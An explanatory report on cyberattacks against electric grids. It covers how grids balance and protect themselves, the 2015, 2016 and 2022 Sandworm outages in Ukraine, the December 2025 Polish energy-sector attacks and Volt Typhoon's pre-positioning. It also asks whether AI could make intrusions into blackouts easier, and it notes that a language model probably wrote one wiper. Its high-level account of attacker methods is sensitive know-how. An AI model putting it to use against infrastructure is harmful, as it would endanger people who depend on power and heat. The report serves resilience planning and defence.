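# AI-assisted attacks on electric grids and what resilience planning can achieve

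## How does a grid work, and what separates a computer intrusion from a blackout?

A cyberattack on an electric grid is an attempt to interrupt or damage the electricity supply through the computers that monitor and run it. Attackers have cut off customers this way only a few times. Far more often, they have achieved only an intrusion, meaning unauthorised access to a network, without causing a blackout. AI models now write software and carry out long technical tasks with little supervision. This raises the questions of whether they make it easier to turn an intrusion into a blackout, and what utilities, governments and communities could do in advance to limit the harm.

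Much of what separates a computer intrusion from a blackout is electrical engineering rather than computer security. Engineers developed these protections against lightning, falling trees and broken machines, and they work in much the same way when an attacker causes the disturbance.

### From the power station to the socket

The *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), divides a grid into generation, transmission and distribution. Power stations generate electricity, the transmission network carries it over long distances at high voltage, and local distribution networks deliver it to customers. High voltage reduces the power lost as heat in the lines, which is proportional to a line's resistance multiplied by the square of the current. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, so it cuts the loss to a quarter.

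Transformers near the power station raise the voltage from 10,000–25,000 volts to 100,000–765,000 volts. Other transformers lower it in stages, to 120 or 240 volts for an American home. The transformers stand in substations, where lines meet, alongside the switches and circuit breakers that can disconnect a line.

Most local grids have joined into larger ones, called interconnections, for reliability and commercial reasons, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). North America has four. FERC staff describe each as "essentially one large machine" because all the conventional generators in it turn in step. Utilities in an interconnection can help each other during problems, but problems can also spread from one utility to another.

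### Keeping supply equal to demand

Grids still store little electricity, although batteries are a growing exception, so power stations must produce it at the moment customers use it. Operators judge the balance between supply and demand by frequency, the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second. The standard is 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, frequency rises. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's large grids, compares this to a water tank in its *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021). Pumps fill the tank, customers drain it, and the level has to stay within tight limits.

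A generator fails somewhere in an interconnection almost every day. For the first few seconds, the momentum of the other spinning turbines, called inertia, feeds energy into the grid and slows the fall in frequency. Within about a minute, governors, which work like a car's cruise control, raise the output of other generators and stop the fall, though frequency settles below its target. Over the next one to ten minutes, the control centre's computers signal selected power stations to bring frequency back to normal. Operators then arrange replacements for whatever might fail next. In an example from FERC staff, the loss of one large generator in Kentucky causes frequency to dip from Miami to Toronto.

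A cyberattack that cuts a grid's communications leaves its fastest defence in place, because inertia and governors respond to the frequency at each machine and need no message from anywhere else. The control centre's slower corrections depend on measurements that arrive every few seconds over a communications network. If that network fails, operators have to make the corrections by telephone and radio, or not at all.

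A sudden change in demand can also upset the balance. In 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centres disconnected at once after a fault on a transmission line, according to Energy-Storage.news' *NERC report says BESS in ERCOT can improve primary frequency response*. The effect on the grid was like that of a large nuclear plant suddenly starting up.

Governors can raise output only if some generators are running below their maximum, so operators hold capacity in reserve. A utility on its own would need a reserve as large as its biggest running unit, but connected utilities can share one. Under what engineers call the N-1 criterion, operators must also run the whole system so that it would survive the sudden loss of its most important generator or transmission facility without overloading anything else. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to get the system ready to survive another.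 In many places they plan for two or three simultaneous losses, for instance where one lightning strike could take out several lines that share the same towers.

The N-1 criterion suits accidents, which mostly happen one at a time or in clusters that planners can foresee. FERC staff point out that a computer attack could affect several companies across the country at once. The criterion offers no guarantee in that case, though the spare capacity it requires still helps.

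### How a failure spreads anyway

When a tree touches a line or lightning hits it, protective relays detect the abnormal current and trip circuit breakers, which disconnect the line. Many faults clear by themselves, so a relay will often reconnect the line after a short delay and isolate it for good only if the fault is still there. If the first relays fail, backup relays disconnect a larger area. As a last resort, if frequency drops dangerously low, other relays cut off blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, which is called load shedding.

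Relays protect equipment as well as supply, and the two aims can conflict. When a relay disconnects a generator to prevent damage, the remaining generators have to make up the lost power. If the strain pushes another generator past its limits, that one disconnects too, and the failure cascades.

On 28 April 2025 a cascading failure blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel, which traced the blackout to many interacting factors in voltage control, generator behaviour and operating practice. None of these was an intrusion, so the case shows how a grid can fail without an attack.

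The problem was excess voltage, not a shortage of power. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow that maintains the electric and magnetic fields in lines and motors without doing useful work. Voltage falls when there is too little reactive power and rises when there is too much. Some Spanish generators had been absorbing the surplus.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows how quickly the grid failed. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts in the province of Granada disconnected. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across five provinces one second later. The disconnected generators stopped absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more generators reached the level at which they disconnect. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was losing synchronism with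 the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

Those three losses come to about 2,000 megawatts, less than a tenth of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that the trade publication Digital Substation reports Spain lost in the end. Load shedding activated in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because it is meant to correct a shortage of generation. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. Spain had more equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58 per cent of that equipment's capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time.

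Control room operators cannot interrupt a chain of events that takes 24 seconds. Whether a disturbance becomes a blackout depends mostly on how much margin the grid has at that moment and how engineers have set its automatic equipment. On another day, customers might well not have noticed the loss of the same 2,000 megawatts. A modest disturbance can therefore be enough for an attacker to cause a blackout, but the attacker cannot count on it.

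### The computers that run a grid

Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or run physical equipment, as opposed to office computing. A control system is the operational technology that runs a plant, a substation or a whole network. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic unit as a loop in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and a motor, valve or breaker makes the correction. The controller is often a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment.

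The control centre oversees these loops. Its computers collect measurements from remote sites, sometimes hundreds of them, show operators the state of the system, and send instructions back to the sites. Most field devices also have their own programming and can act without instructions from the centre.

Control systems were once isolated. Utilities have since connected many of them to office networks and, directly or indirectly, to the internet, because remote maintenance and live production data save money. NIST still recommends keeping the office and control networks separate, with any traffic between them passing through a buffer zone. It also recommends that staff have separate accounts for each network, so that a password stolen from an office worker does not give access to the control network. Some operators also install one-way gateways, which let measurements leave the control network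 but block all incoming traffic.

Office security practices work poorly for the operational technology that runs a grid. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while operational technology often lasts 10 to 15 or longer. An office can restart a server at short notice, but a grid operator may have to schedule an interruption days or weeks ahead and test each software update thoroughly beforehand. NIST also treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

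### Five outcomes, from intrusion to lasting damage

News coverage tends to use "grid hack" for everything from a stolen password to a citywide blackout. This section separates five outcomes, listed here from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Outcome | What has happened | What customers notice | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intrusion | Someone has unauthorised access to a network | Nothing | Finding the intruder and closing off the access |
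| 2. Loss of remote view or control | Operators cannot see or steer equipment from a distance | Usually nothing | Repairing links or devices; sending crews to the sites |
| 3. Plant or local outage | A power station stops, or part of a distribution network loses supply | Nothing if reserves cover the plant; a power cut if a local network fails | Restarting the plant or switching supply back on, by hand if necessary |
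| 4. Regional blackout | A cascade shuts down a large part of the grid | Everyone in the region loses power | Rebuilding the grid section by section |
| 5. Lasting equipment damage | Generators, transformers or other power equipment need major repair or replacement | Anything from nothing to months of shortage | Spares, repair or new manufacture |

An attack does not have to pass through every row of the table. A ruined transformer may not interrupt anyone's supply if the grid has spare capacity, and a blackout may leave all equipment undamaged. Intruders sometimes gain access without disrupting anything at first and keep it so that they could cause disruption later, which is called pre-positioning.

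Generators can keep producing power after their operators lose remote control of them. On 24 February 2022, a satellite link failed and the German turbine maker Enercon lost most of its remote monitoring and control of 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts. The turbines kept running and regulated themselves, according to a company statement carried by the wind-industry site Evwind. Each had its own controller on site, and the satellite link only connected it to the service staff. Enercon later received confirmation that a cyberattack on the satellite network had caused the failure and that its turbines were not the target, according to Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption*. More than 30 Polish wind and solar farms also kept producing after an attack in December 2025 cut their links to the network operator, according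 to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026).

In the Enercon case, the manufacturer could no longer monitor its turbines, but grid operators had their own separate connections and could still order the turbines to reduce output. Germany's cybersecurity agency, quoted by Euronews (2022), therefore expected no effect on grid stability. Losing monitoring could do more harm if it happened to the grid operators. In a scenario described by NIST, operators who can no longer monitor or control a large generating unit may have to take it offline, which causes a transmission substation to lose power, and the imbalance spreads. False readings can be more dangerous than missing ones because they can lead operators to take the wrong action. North American rules treat a loss of monitoring or control at a control centre as serious in itself, and a NERC standard in force since 2019 requires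 companies to report any complete loss that lasts 30 minutes or more at a staffed centre.

Reserves, the N-1 margin and relays keep a local outage from becoming a regional blackout. If they fail and no neighbouring grid that still has power can help, operators need a black start. They restart the grid from the few power stations that can start without outside electricity, then connect the resulting islands to one another. Portugal restored its supply partly this way after the 2025 blackout. Power Peak Digest, a trade publication, reports that some early black-start attempts failed and that the transmission system was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning in Portugal and at 04:00 in Spain.

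Lasting damage to equipment can prolong a blackout, and large transformers are the usual worry. They are often built to a unique design and slow to manufacture, so a utility cannot simply order a replacement from stock. Many utilities keep spares for this reason.

### Preventing, limiting and restoring

Resilience is the ability to keep essential supply going during a disruption and to restore the rest quickly. Prevention, or keeping intruders out, contributes to resilience but is a different job. A utility with excellent passwords is still not very resilient if it has no plan for working without its control system.

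The security objectives that NIST sets for operational technology cover prevention, limitation and restoration. Prevention means restricting access to networks and fixing software flaws. Limitation starts once an intruder is inside. It includes detecting the intruder early, keeping duplicates of critical components, and being able to step down from full automation to a mode in which operators do more, and finally to running everything by hand. Manual operation can be too slow for some grid problems, as Spain's half-connected voltage equipment shows. Restoration covers recovery plans, backups, spares, trained crews and black start. NIST calls incidents "inevitable", so it does not treat good prevention as a reason to skip limitation or restoration.

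The three also differ in how much their effectiveness depends on the attacker. A firewall is less effective against a more capable intruder, and AI could plausibly supply that capability. A spare transformer or a rehearsed black start helps about as much whether a storm, a mistake or an attack caused the outage. But an attack can slow restoration in a way a storm does not, because operators have to work out whether they can still trust a control system before they rely on it to rebuild the grid.

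## Which cyberattacks have cut off electricity, and for how long?

As of December 2026, investigators have confirmed three blackouts caused by cyberattacks, all in Ukraine, in December 2015, December 2016 and October 2022. Power returned within hours in the two cases with reliable figures. Ukraine also stopped an attack at the last moment in April 2022. Whether a cyberattack blacked out Caracas in January 2026 is still in dispute.

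| Attack | How long the intruders had access first | Supply lost | Time to full restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015, three distribution companies | More than six months | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours |
| December 2016, one substation in the Kyiv area | No firm public figure | About 200 megawatts | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| April 2022, foiled | About six weeks | At most one line, very briefly | Not applicable |
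| October 2022, one operator's substations | About four months | No public figure | Unconfirmed |

### December 2015: three companies within half an hour

On 23 December 2015 Kyivoblenergo, a regional distribution company, told customers that someone had broken into its computers and that 30 substations had been disconnected for three hours from about 3:35 p.m. The estimated number of customers affected soon rose from 80,000 to about 225,000, as it emerged that attackers had hit three distribution companies, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). SANS is a security training institute, and E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information.

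The published figures differ, but not enough to change the scale of the event. The analysis gives a total of "at least 27" substations for all three companies, fewer than Kyivoblenergo alone had announced, and suggests that the true number was higher. The UK government's later statement, *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks*, says that 230,000 people lost power for between one and six hours. SANS and E-ISAC rated the attack's effect on Ukraine's power system as low, though it was serious for the companies.

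*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, draws on interviews in Ukraine by a team from several US agencies with staff at six organisations. The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other. Several people working remotely took over the companies' control systems and opened circuit breakers. They also erased data on computers and disabled communications equipment at substations, which the US team saw as an attempt to slow the repair.

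The companies restored supply by sending engineers to operate the substations by hand. This took six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025), even though the attackers had also cut backup power to a telephone system the companies relied on. The control systems took much longer to recover, and all three companies were still running with restrictions when the US team published its account two months later.

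Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services almost at once, but other governments took years to do so publicly. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over attacks including those that caused the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. The charges remain unproven, as the U.S. Department of Justice notes in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. Britain has also blamed the unit, which security researchers call Sandworm. In 2021 the US government updated the CISA account to attribute the 2015 attack to Russian state actors.

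### December 2016: one substation at midnight

Almost a year later, around midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation failed and parts of northern Kyiv and the surrounding region lost power. Vsevolod Kovalchuk, the head of the national power company Ukrenergo, said that staff switched the equipment to manual mode, began restoring supply 30 minutes later and finished within an hour and 15 minutes. Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016) reported this the next day, when the company described outside interference only as a possibility.

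Kovalchuk put the loss at 200 megawatts, about a fifth of Kyiv's nighttime consumption, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*. The British government later said a fifth of Kyiv lost power for an hour. A fifth of the city's consumption need not mean a fifth of its residents, and Ukrenergo's version is closer to the source.

Britain calls the software used in this attack the first known malware designed specifically to disrupt electricity grids. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have attributed this attack and the foiled one of April 2022 to the GRU, according to UC Santa Cruz (2024).

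### 2022: a near miss, then an outage hidden by missiles

Six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Sandworm tried again with an updated version of the 2016 software. The group had entered a Ukrainian energy company's network in February and set the attack for 8 April. CyberScoop's *Russian hackers thwarted in attempt to take out electrical grid, Ukrainians say* reports that unnamed partners warned Ukraine the day before, and that Ukrainian responders stopped the attack with help from Microsoft and the Slovak security firm ESET.

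The company's grid served about two million people, a number that news coverage often repeats. An official estimated that this many people would have lost power if the attack had done critical damage, but nobody knows how much of the grid would have failed.

The claim that nothing happened is not quite certain. A leaked report from Ukraine's computer emergency team said the hackers had briefly switched off nine stations. Victor Zhora, the cybersecurity agency's deputy chief, called that report preliminary. The agency then said it knew of one substation with up to nine outgoing lines, one of which might have been idle for a very short time. That would explain the figure of nine, but outsiders cannot check the agency's account.

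In October 2022 Sandworm succeeded in cutting off electricity in Ukraine. The main source is *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, by Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) at Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the attack for the victim. The intruders were inside the network by June and may have had access to the substations' control system for up to three months. On 10 October they used that system to cause an outage, most likely by opening breakers. On the same day Russia began several days of missile strikes on critical infrastructure, including in the victim's city. Two days later the attackers released a wiper, malicious software that destroys data, on the operator's office computers.

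Mandiant has not named the operator or the city, or said how many customers were affected, partly for security, since the details would show Russia how well its attack had worked. Mandiant's Nathan Brubaker also said that investigators were "not able to disentangle all of the events" that day, so they could not isolate the outage. The missile strikes had led Ukraine to order emergency shutdowns lasting several hours, according to The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes*.

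One article, Tomlinson's *Cyber attackers shut off power in Ukraine again*, gives a duration of 90 minutes to two hours but cites no source for it. The figure is consistent with a remark by another Mandiant employee, Chris Sistrunk, that the event "did not last very long", but given Brubaker's statement, it is best treated as unconfirmed. Sistrunk said that the Ukrainians restored the power themselves but did not describe how.

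### What the attackers needed besides access

The 2015 intruders also entered three other organisations, some of them outside the energy sector, but disrupted nothing there. They caused the blackout by operating the power companies' control systems, which they had learned to use. The malicious software found at the companies could not have caused the outage by itself. SANS and E-ISAC stress this because early press reports had treated the software as the cause.

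The attackers spent most of their time on that learning. They had been inside for more than six months, and the three companies used different systems to manage their networks, so what the attackers learned at one company only partly helped at the next. SANS and E-ISAC considered the group's greatest strengths to be long reconnaissance and the ability to coordinate an attack across many sites, ahead of its tools or technical expertise. They were also highly confident that the attackers had rehearsed, probably on their own equipment. Nobody observed a rehearsal, but it is a plausible inference from how smoothly the attack went.

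By 2022, Sandworm seems to have become quicker at preparing attacks. Proska and colleagues estimate that it may have developed the operational technology part of its October attack in as little as two months. It used functions already in the victim's software, so it probably didn't have to write specialised code. The group may have been ready three weeks early and waited for the right moment.

The drop from six months to two partly reflects a difference in what was measured. The six months are how long the intruders had access in 2015, while the two months are an estimate of how long one component took to develop. The October 2022 attackers had been in the wider network for about four months. Sandworm also got faster partly by attempting less. The 2015 attack hit three companies and combined several kinds of disruption. In October 2022 the attackers did little in the control system beyond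 switching off substations, and Mandiant saw signs that different parts of the team had failed to coordinate.

It is less clear how far such knowledge applies in other countries. SANS and E-ISAC saw nothing in the 2015 methods that would work only in Ukraine, and Mandiant thinks Sandworm could develop similar attacks on other manufacturers' control systems. Both warnings concern general methods, and an attacker would still have to study each new site. The same method could also affect different grids differently.

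### Why the power came back within hours

In 2015, and probably in October 2022, the attackers cut power by opening circuit breakers, and power returns once the breakers are closed again. The 2015 attackers ruined communications devices and computers but did little damage to the electrical equipment. The rest of the Ukrainian grid stayed live in both 2015 and 2016, so operators did not need a black start.

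Engineers restored the remaining power by driving to substations and switching manually, so disabling the remote controls achieved little. Manual recovery requires enough crews who know how to do it, and a utility that has let those skills lapse is unlikely to recover in six hours. It also gets harder as the number of sites grows. In 2015 the attackers disconnected roughly 30 substations across three companies, each with its own staff.

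Ukraine's defenders also deserve some of the credit for the lack of long cyber-caused blackouts there. John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst, argued that Russian groups kept trying throughout the war and that good defence explains why the October incident was so isolated. The April case supports this, although the Ukrainians caught that attack only after a tip-off. Other grids might therefore not do as well against the same attackers.

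Quick recovery also depends on the equipment surviving, and the 2016 attackers apparently meant to damage it. Besides cutting off power, they tried to disable the relays that protect equipment, but that part of the attack failed. Most analysts at first saw the attack as a disruption much like the one in 2015. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, later concluded that the outage was probably only a first step towards physical destruction. Its researcher Joe Slowik also thought the attackers had hoped for much wider outages, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek.

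Dragos inferred this intent from what the software contained, but an attacker who wanted only a one-hour blackout would seem to have had little reason to target the relays. If Dragos is right, the shortest of the well-documented outages came from the most dangerous attack, and the hours of lost supply understate how serious it was. The failure also matters, because a group with a state's resources and a year of experience since its last blackout could switch off a substation but could not get the destructive part of the attack to work.

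### How do these attacks compare with bullets and missiles?

Physical attacks have done far more harm to electricity supply than cyberattacks. In late 2022, around the time of the October cyberattack, Russian missiles and drones caused outages in Ukraine every day, sometimes several times a day. The outages often left millions of people without water, heating or internet access, The Record reports. Most of the strikes on infrastructure hit the transmission network, especially substations and large transformers, which are hard to replace. Sistrunk noted that the outage from the cyberattack was short, but the rockets and bombs damaged substation equipment that nobody could restore right away. Ukraine needed stocks of spare equipment to repair this damage, whereas recovering from the cyberattacks mostly took people.

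The gap was still there four years later. In January 2026, *Operational Situation in Ukraine's Energy System* (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, 2026) reported that strikes had done so much damage around Kyiv that distributors had suspended the published schedule of hourly power cuts and were imposing restrictions as needed. On 2 December 2026, Kyiv was again going through prolonged outages after Russian strikes. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that pro-Russian hackers attacked the city's electricity distributor at the same time and took down its website, which residents use to find out about the outages.

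A shooting at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022 appears to have caused about as much lost service as the 2015 cyberattack, or more, though the cyberattack took a military intelligence unit more than half a year. About 45,000 customers lost power in the shooting, and the utility, Duke Energy, needed four days to restore everyone because the gunfire had damaged equipment. The cyberattack cut off 225,000 customers for up to six hours. In customer-hours, the number of customers without power multiplied by the hours they were without it, the cyberattack caused at most 1.35 million and the shooting at most around 4 million. Both figures are upper limits because many customers got their power back sooner.

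The comparison somewhat understates the threat from cyberattacks. A gunman has to go to the site, while the 2015 attackers hit three companies at once from a distance, and foreign governments took years to formally name them. A state can also launch a cyberattack in peacetime, when it would not fire a missile, and in wartime it can combine the two. Alvaro Cardenas, a computer scientist at UC Santa Cruz, sees the 2022 attacks as part of a pattern in which cyber and physical attacks reinforce each other, though the evidence for deliberate coordination is weaker than that suggests. Mandiant noted the overlap in timing in October 2022 but said it lacked the evidence to establish a link.

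### Is three the right number?

The count is probably too low. Mandiant did not publish its findings on the 10 October 2022 outage until 9 November 2023, so for 13 months a public tally would have listed only two attacks. Other governments and companies share Ukraine's reasons for secrecy, and a short outage during a war or a storm is easy to blame on something else.

The SANS team was privately sceptical when Ukraine first blamed hackers in 2015, because industrial companies often blame ordinary breakdowns on unrelated malicious software they find on their computers. The team changed its mind after seeing samples of the software, interviews with operators who had been present, and confirmation from several private companies. Few cases since then have had as much public evidence.

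A cyberattack may have caused the Caracas blackout of 3 January 2026, which happened as US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. President Donald Trump said that the city's lights "were largely turned off due to a certain expertise that we have", and US officials told The New York Times that cyberattacks had caused the outages, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. Former officials and security experts also saw signs of a military cyber operation, but Venezuela's grid was already exceptionally fragile, according to Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026).

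However, Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* points out that photographs and videos show heavy physical damage to at least three Venezuelan substations. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the US military has not said whether its cyber forces disrupted anything or only gathered intelligence. It is unusual for the side accused of an attack to take credit for it, and a cyber operation may well have played a part. But nobody has shown publicly how much of the blackout was caused by a cyber operation rather than explosives, so it does not belong in the confirmed total yet. Accepting the officials' account would bring that total to four.

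Two other reports from 2026 do not change the number. In August, British media reported that suspected Iranian hackers had shut down a small power plant for four days, longer than any of the Ukrainian outages. The breach did not threaten the wider British grid, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* (2026), so it disabled a plant without causing a blackout. In late November, The Times of India reported that a cyberattack had blacked out several Israeli cities, but it gave no confirmed culprit or method, according to a summary in Industrial Cyber Brief's *Report claims cyberattack caused blackout across several Israeli cities* (2026). Without confirmation from an investigator or the grid operator, the report remains unverified.

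## What have intruders done in energy networks since 2023?

Since 2023, intruders have broken into wind farms, heating plants, power companies and at least one British power station. Nobody has shown that the intrusions described below cut off any customer's electricity. At most, the intruders stopped single generating units, a turbine in Poland in December 2025 and a small British plant in July 2026. They may have done more in the Caracas blackout and the reported attack on Israeli cities, but nobody has confirmed a cyber cause in either case.

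The table places each case on the five-step scale from the first section: (1) intrusion, (2) loss of remote view or control, (3) plant or local outage, (4) regional blackout and (5) lasting equipment damage.

| Case | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Danish energy companies, May 2023 | Intruders entered 22 companies | 1, possibly 2 at a few |
| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | Long-term access to American infrastructure companies, some in energy | 1 |
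| Polish wind and solar farms, December 2025 | At least 30 lost contact with network operators but kept generating | 2 |
| Large Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | Months of access, then a wiper that failed | 1 |
| Smaller Polish heat and power plant, December 2025 | A turbine stopped for a short time | 3 |
| British power plant, July 2026 | Offline for four days | 3 |
| China-backed operation, disrupted August 2026 | Years of activity against power companies and others | 1 at most, on public evidence |
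| Iran-linked attacks on American industrial sites, 2023–2026 | Access to controllers in several sectors, with some disruption | 1 or 2 for energy, details unpublished |

### Poland's wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, concluded that one group had carried out all the attacks. It compared them to arson because their only aim was destruction.

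Each wind or solar farm sends its power through a substation that raises the voltage to 110,000 volts. These substations usually have no staff, so the local distribution company monitors and operates them remotely through an on-site controller. The attackers got in through remote-access equipment and ruined the controllers, so the distribution companies could no longer monitor the farms or send them instructions. The turbines and solar panels kept generating power because they did not depend on the controllers to do so.

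In two cases the attackers also disabled protective relays. This was potentially more serious than losing communication, because a substation with a disabled relay is less protected if a fault follows. The attackers left some equipment in a state that would slow its repair and erased records that investigators needed. The destruction within individual substations seems to have been at least partly automated, which may help explain how one group damaged so many sites in a day.

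The Polish distribution companies lost their connection to the farms. While the fault lasted, they could not have remotely told the farms to cut output if the grid had needed it. This left them worse off than the German grid operators in the 2022 Enercon case, who kept their own connections to the turbines.

The attack did not affect the stability of the Polish power system, according to the national transmission operator. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the system "during the period in question".

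Grid operators hold reserves for sudden losses of generation, so Poland could plausibly have done without 30 mostly modest sites. But a loss that is harmless on one day can be dangerous on another, as the Spanish blackout had shown eight months earlier. CERT Polska's judgement is therefore good evidence about these farms in that week, but weaker evidence about wind and solar farms in general.

### Two heat and power plants

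The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, so of the late December targets it had the most obvious potential for harm. CERT Polska found signs of intruders there going back to March 2025. Between March and July they stole login details and explored the network, with a particular interest in industrial automation. Intruders were active again late in the year, and on 29 December they tried to spread a wiper through the plant's internal network. Security software blocked it, and the plant kept supplying heat.

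CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people carried out both periods of activity, but it thought a single group was more likely, partly because the first intruders stole a large set of credentials and then did nothing visible with them. If it was one group, it had access to the plant, or the means to regain it, for about nine months before it tried to destroy anything. That is somewhat longer than the attackers spent inside the Ukrainian companies before the 2015 blackout.

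It is unclear how much heat customers would have lost if the wiper had worked, because a plant may be able to run for a time with many of its computers down. But in January 2024, according to Dragos, an attack on a heating company in Lviv, in western Ukraine, left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) described another attack from the same month, on a smaller heat and power plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, and the plant could no longer produce electricity and heat together. Until the report appeared, more than seven months after the Polish attacks, the public had no reason to think that the attacks had stopped any generation.

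The plant's operators responded quickly, so the outage was short and customers' heating was not interrupted. Staff have more time to act in a heating network than in an electricity grid, because the water in the pipes stays warm for a while after a plant stops, whereas a grid can collapse in seconds. Many plants of this kind can also keep producing heat while the turbine is down, though CERT Polska credits the operators' response.

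Investigators needed more than three months to work out that the attackers had got in through a private communications network. CERT Polska believed nobody had seen this route used in a real attack on operational technology before. Similar setups are common in Poland and, as far as the team knows, in other countries, so it published recommendations for other operators.

The follow-up changes the assessment of the whole campaign. The first report indicated that the attackers had damaged controllers, relays and computers at the farms but left generation running. It now appears that they also stopped a generating unit at the smallest and least prominent of the known energy targets. Losing a turbine at one local plant matters little to a national grid, but the attack physically disrupted generation and did not just cause a loss of data.

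### Which Russian group was it?

Investigators agree that the evidence points to Russia but disagree about which part of the Russian state was involved. CERT Polska found that the hijacked servers and network devices the attackers used as go-betweens largely matched the infrastructure of a group known by names including Static Tundra, Berserk Bear and Dragonfly. The FBI has linked this group to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Slovak firm ESET instead attributed the attack, with medium confidence, to Sandworm, the military intelligence unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts. Dragos reached a similar view.

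The evidence that Sandworm was responsible is largely the malicious software and the group's record. Sandworm has repeatedly attacked energy companies in Ukraine and has attacked Polish organisations before. CERT Polska also found that the wiper at the heat plant resembled earlier Sandworm tools, but too slightly to prove anything. The script that launched the wiper used a technique familiar from Sandworm's attacks but shared no code with them. A second wiper, at the manufacturing company, did not help identify the attacker, because a language model had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive features.

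CERT Polska's evidence seems the stronger of the two because it concerns the connections the attackers used, while wipers all do much the same job and can easily look alike. CERT Polska's evidence is not conclusive, since two Russian groups could have worked together or one could have used the other's infrastructure. CERT Polska says it cannot determine whether Sandworm took part.

Which group was responsible matters in practice. Sandworm has been sabotaging energy companies for a decade, so if it attacked Poland, a known saboteur has moved to a new country. The other group has long been interested in the energy sector, but nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack before. If it was responsible, utilities that have found it in their networks and assumed it was spying face a greater threat than they thought.

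### Access kept for later

Pre-positioning is hard to tell apart from spying because in both cases an intruder quietly enters a network, studies it and stays. Customers notice nothing, and the network's owner may not notice for years.

The best-known intruder is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that Microsoft named and described in May 2023. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies warned that the group had entered the office networks of American organisations in communications, energy, transport and water. It had kept its access to some of those networks for at least five years. The agencies had high confidence that the group was preparing to move from office networks into operational technology and disrupt it in a crisis or war with the United States. China denies involvement.

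The agencies inferred this purpose from the group's targets and conduct, which did not fit ordinary espionage. Many victims held little that a spy would want, and the group gathered information that would help someone reach or understand control systems. It used legitimate accounts and ordinary administrative software, so its activity looked much like that of the victims' own staff.

One of the victims was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Dragos, which helped investigate, found that the intruders had been in the utility's network for more than 300 days and had taken information about its operating procedures and grid layout. No customers lost power, and the utility then changed its network to make the stolen information less useful.

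All of this counts as intrusion, the lowest step on the five-step scale, which can make it look less serious than it is. The attackers behind the 2015 blackout in Ukraine needed months to learn their victims' systems, and an intruder who has been present for five years could have done that work long before a crisis begins. Outage counts are also a poor measure of pre-positioning, which by definition has not yet caused an outage.

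Such intrusions do not necessarily lead to blackouts. An intruder in a company's office network still has to reach the control system, which is harder if the two networks are well separated. Intruders can also lose access when staff change passwords or companies replace equipment, and one thorough investigation can undo years of their work. No public evidence shows that Volt Typhoon has disrupted electricity supply, so nobody outside the group knows whether it could do so on demand, or at how many companies at once.

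In August 2026 American authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had used hijacked internet-connected devices in a years-long campaign. Its targets included power companies and the US Department of Energy, according to court records described in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). Such targets attract both spies and saboteurs, so the choice of targets does not show whether the operation was pre-positioning for sabotage.

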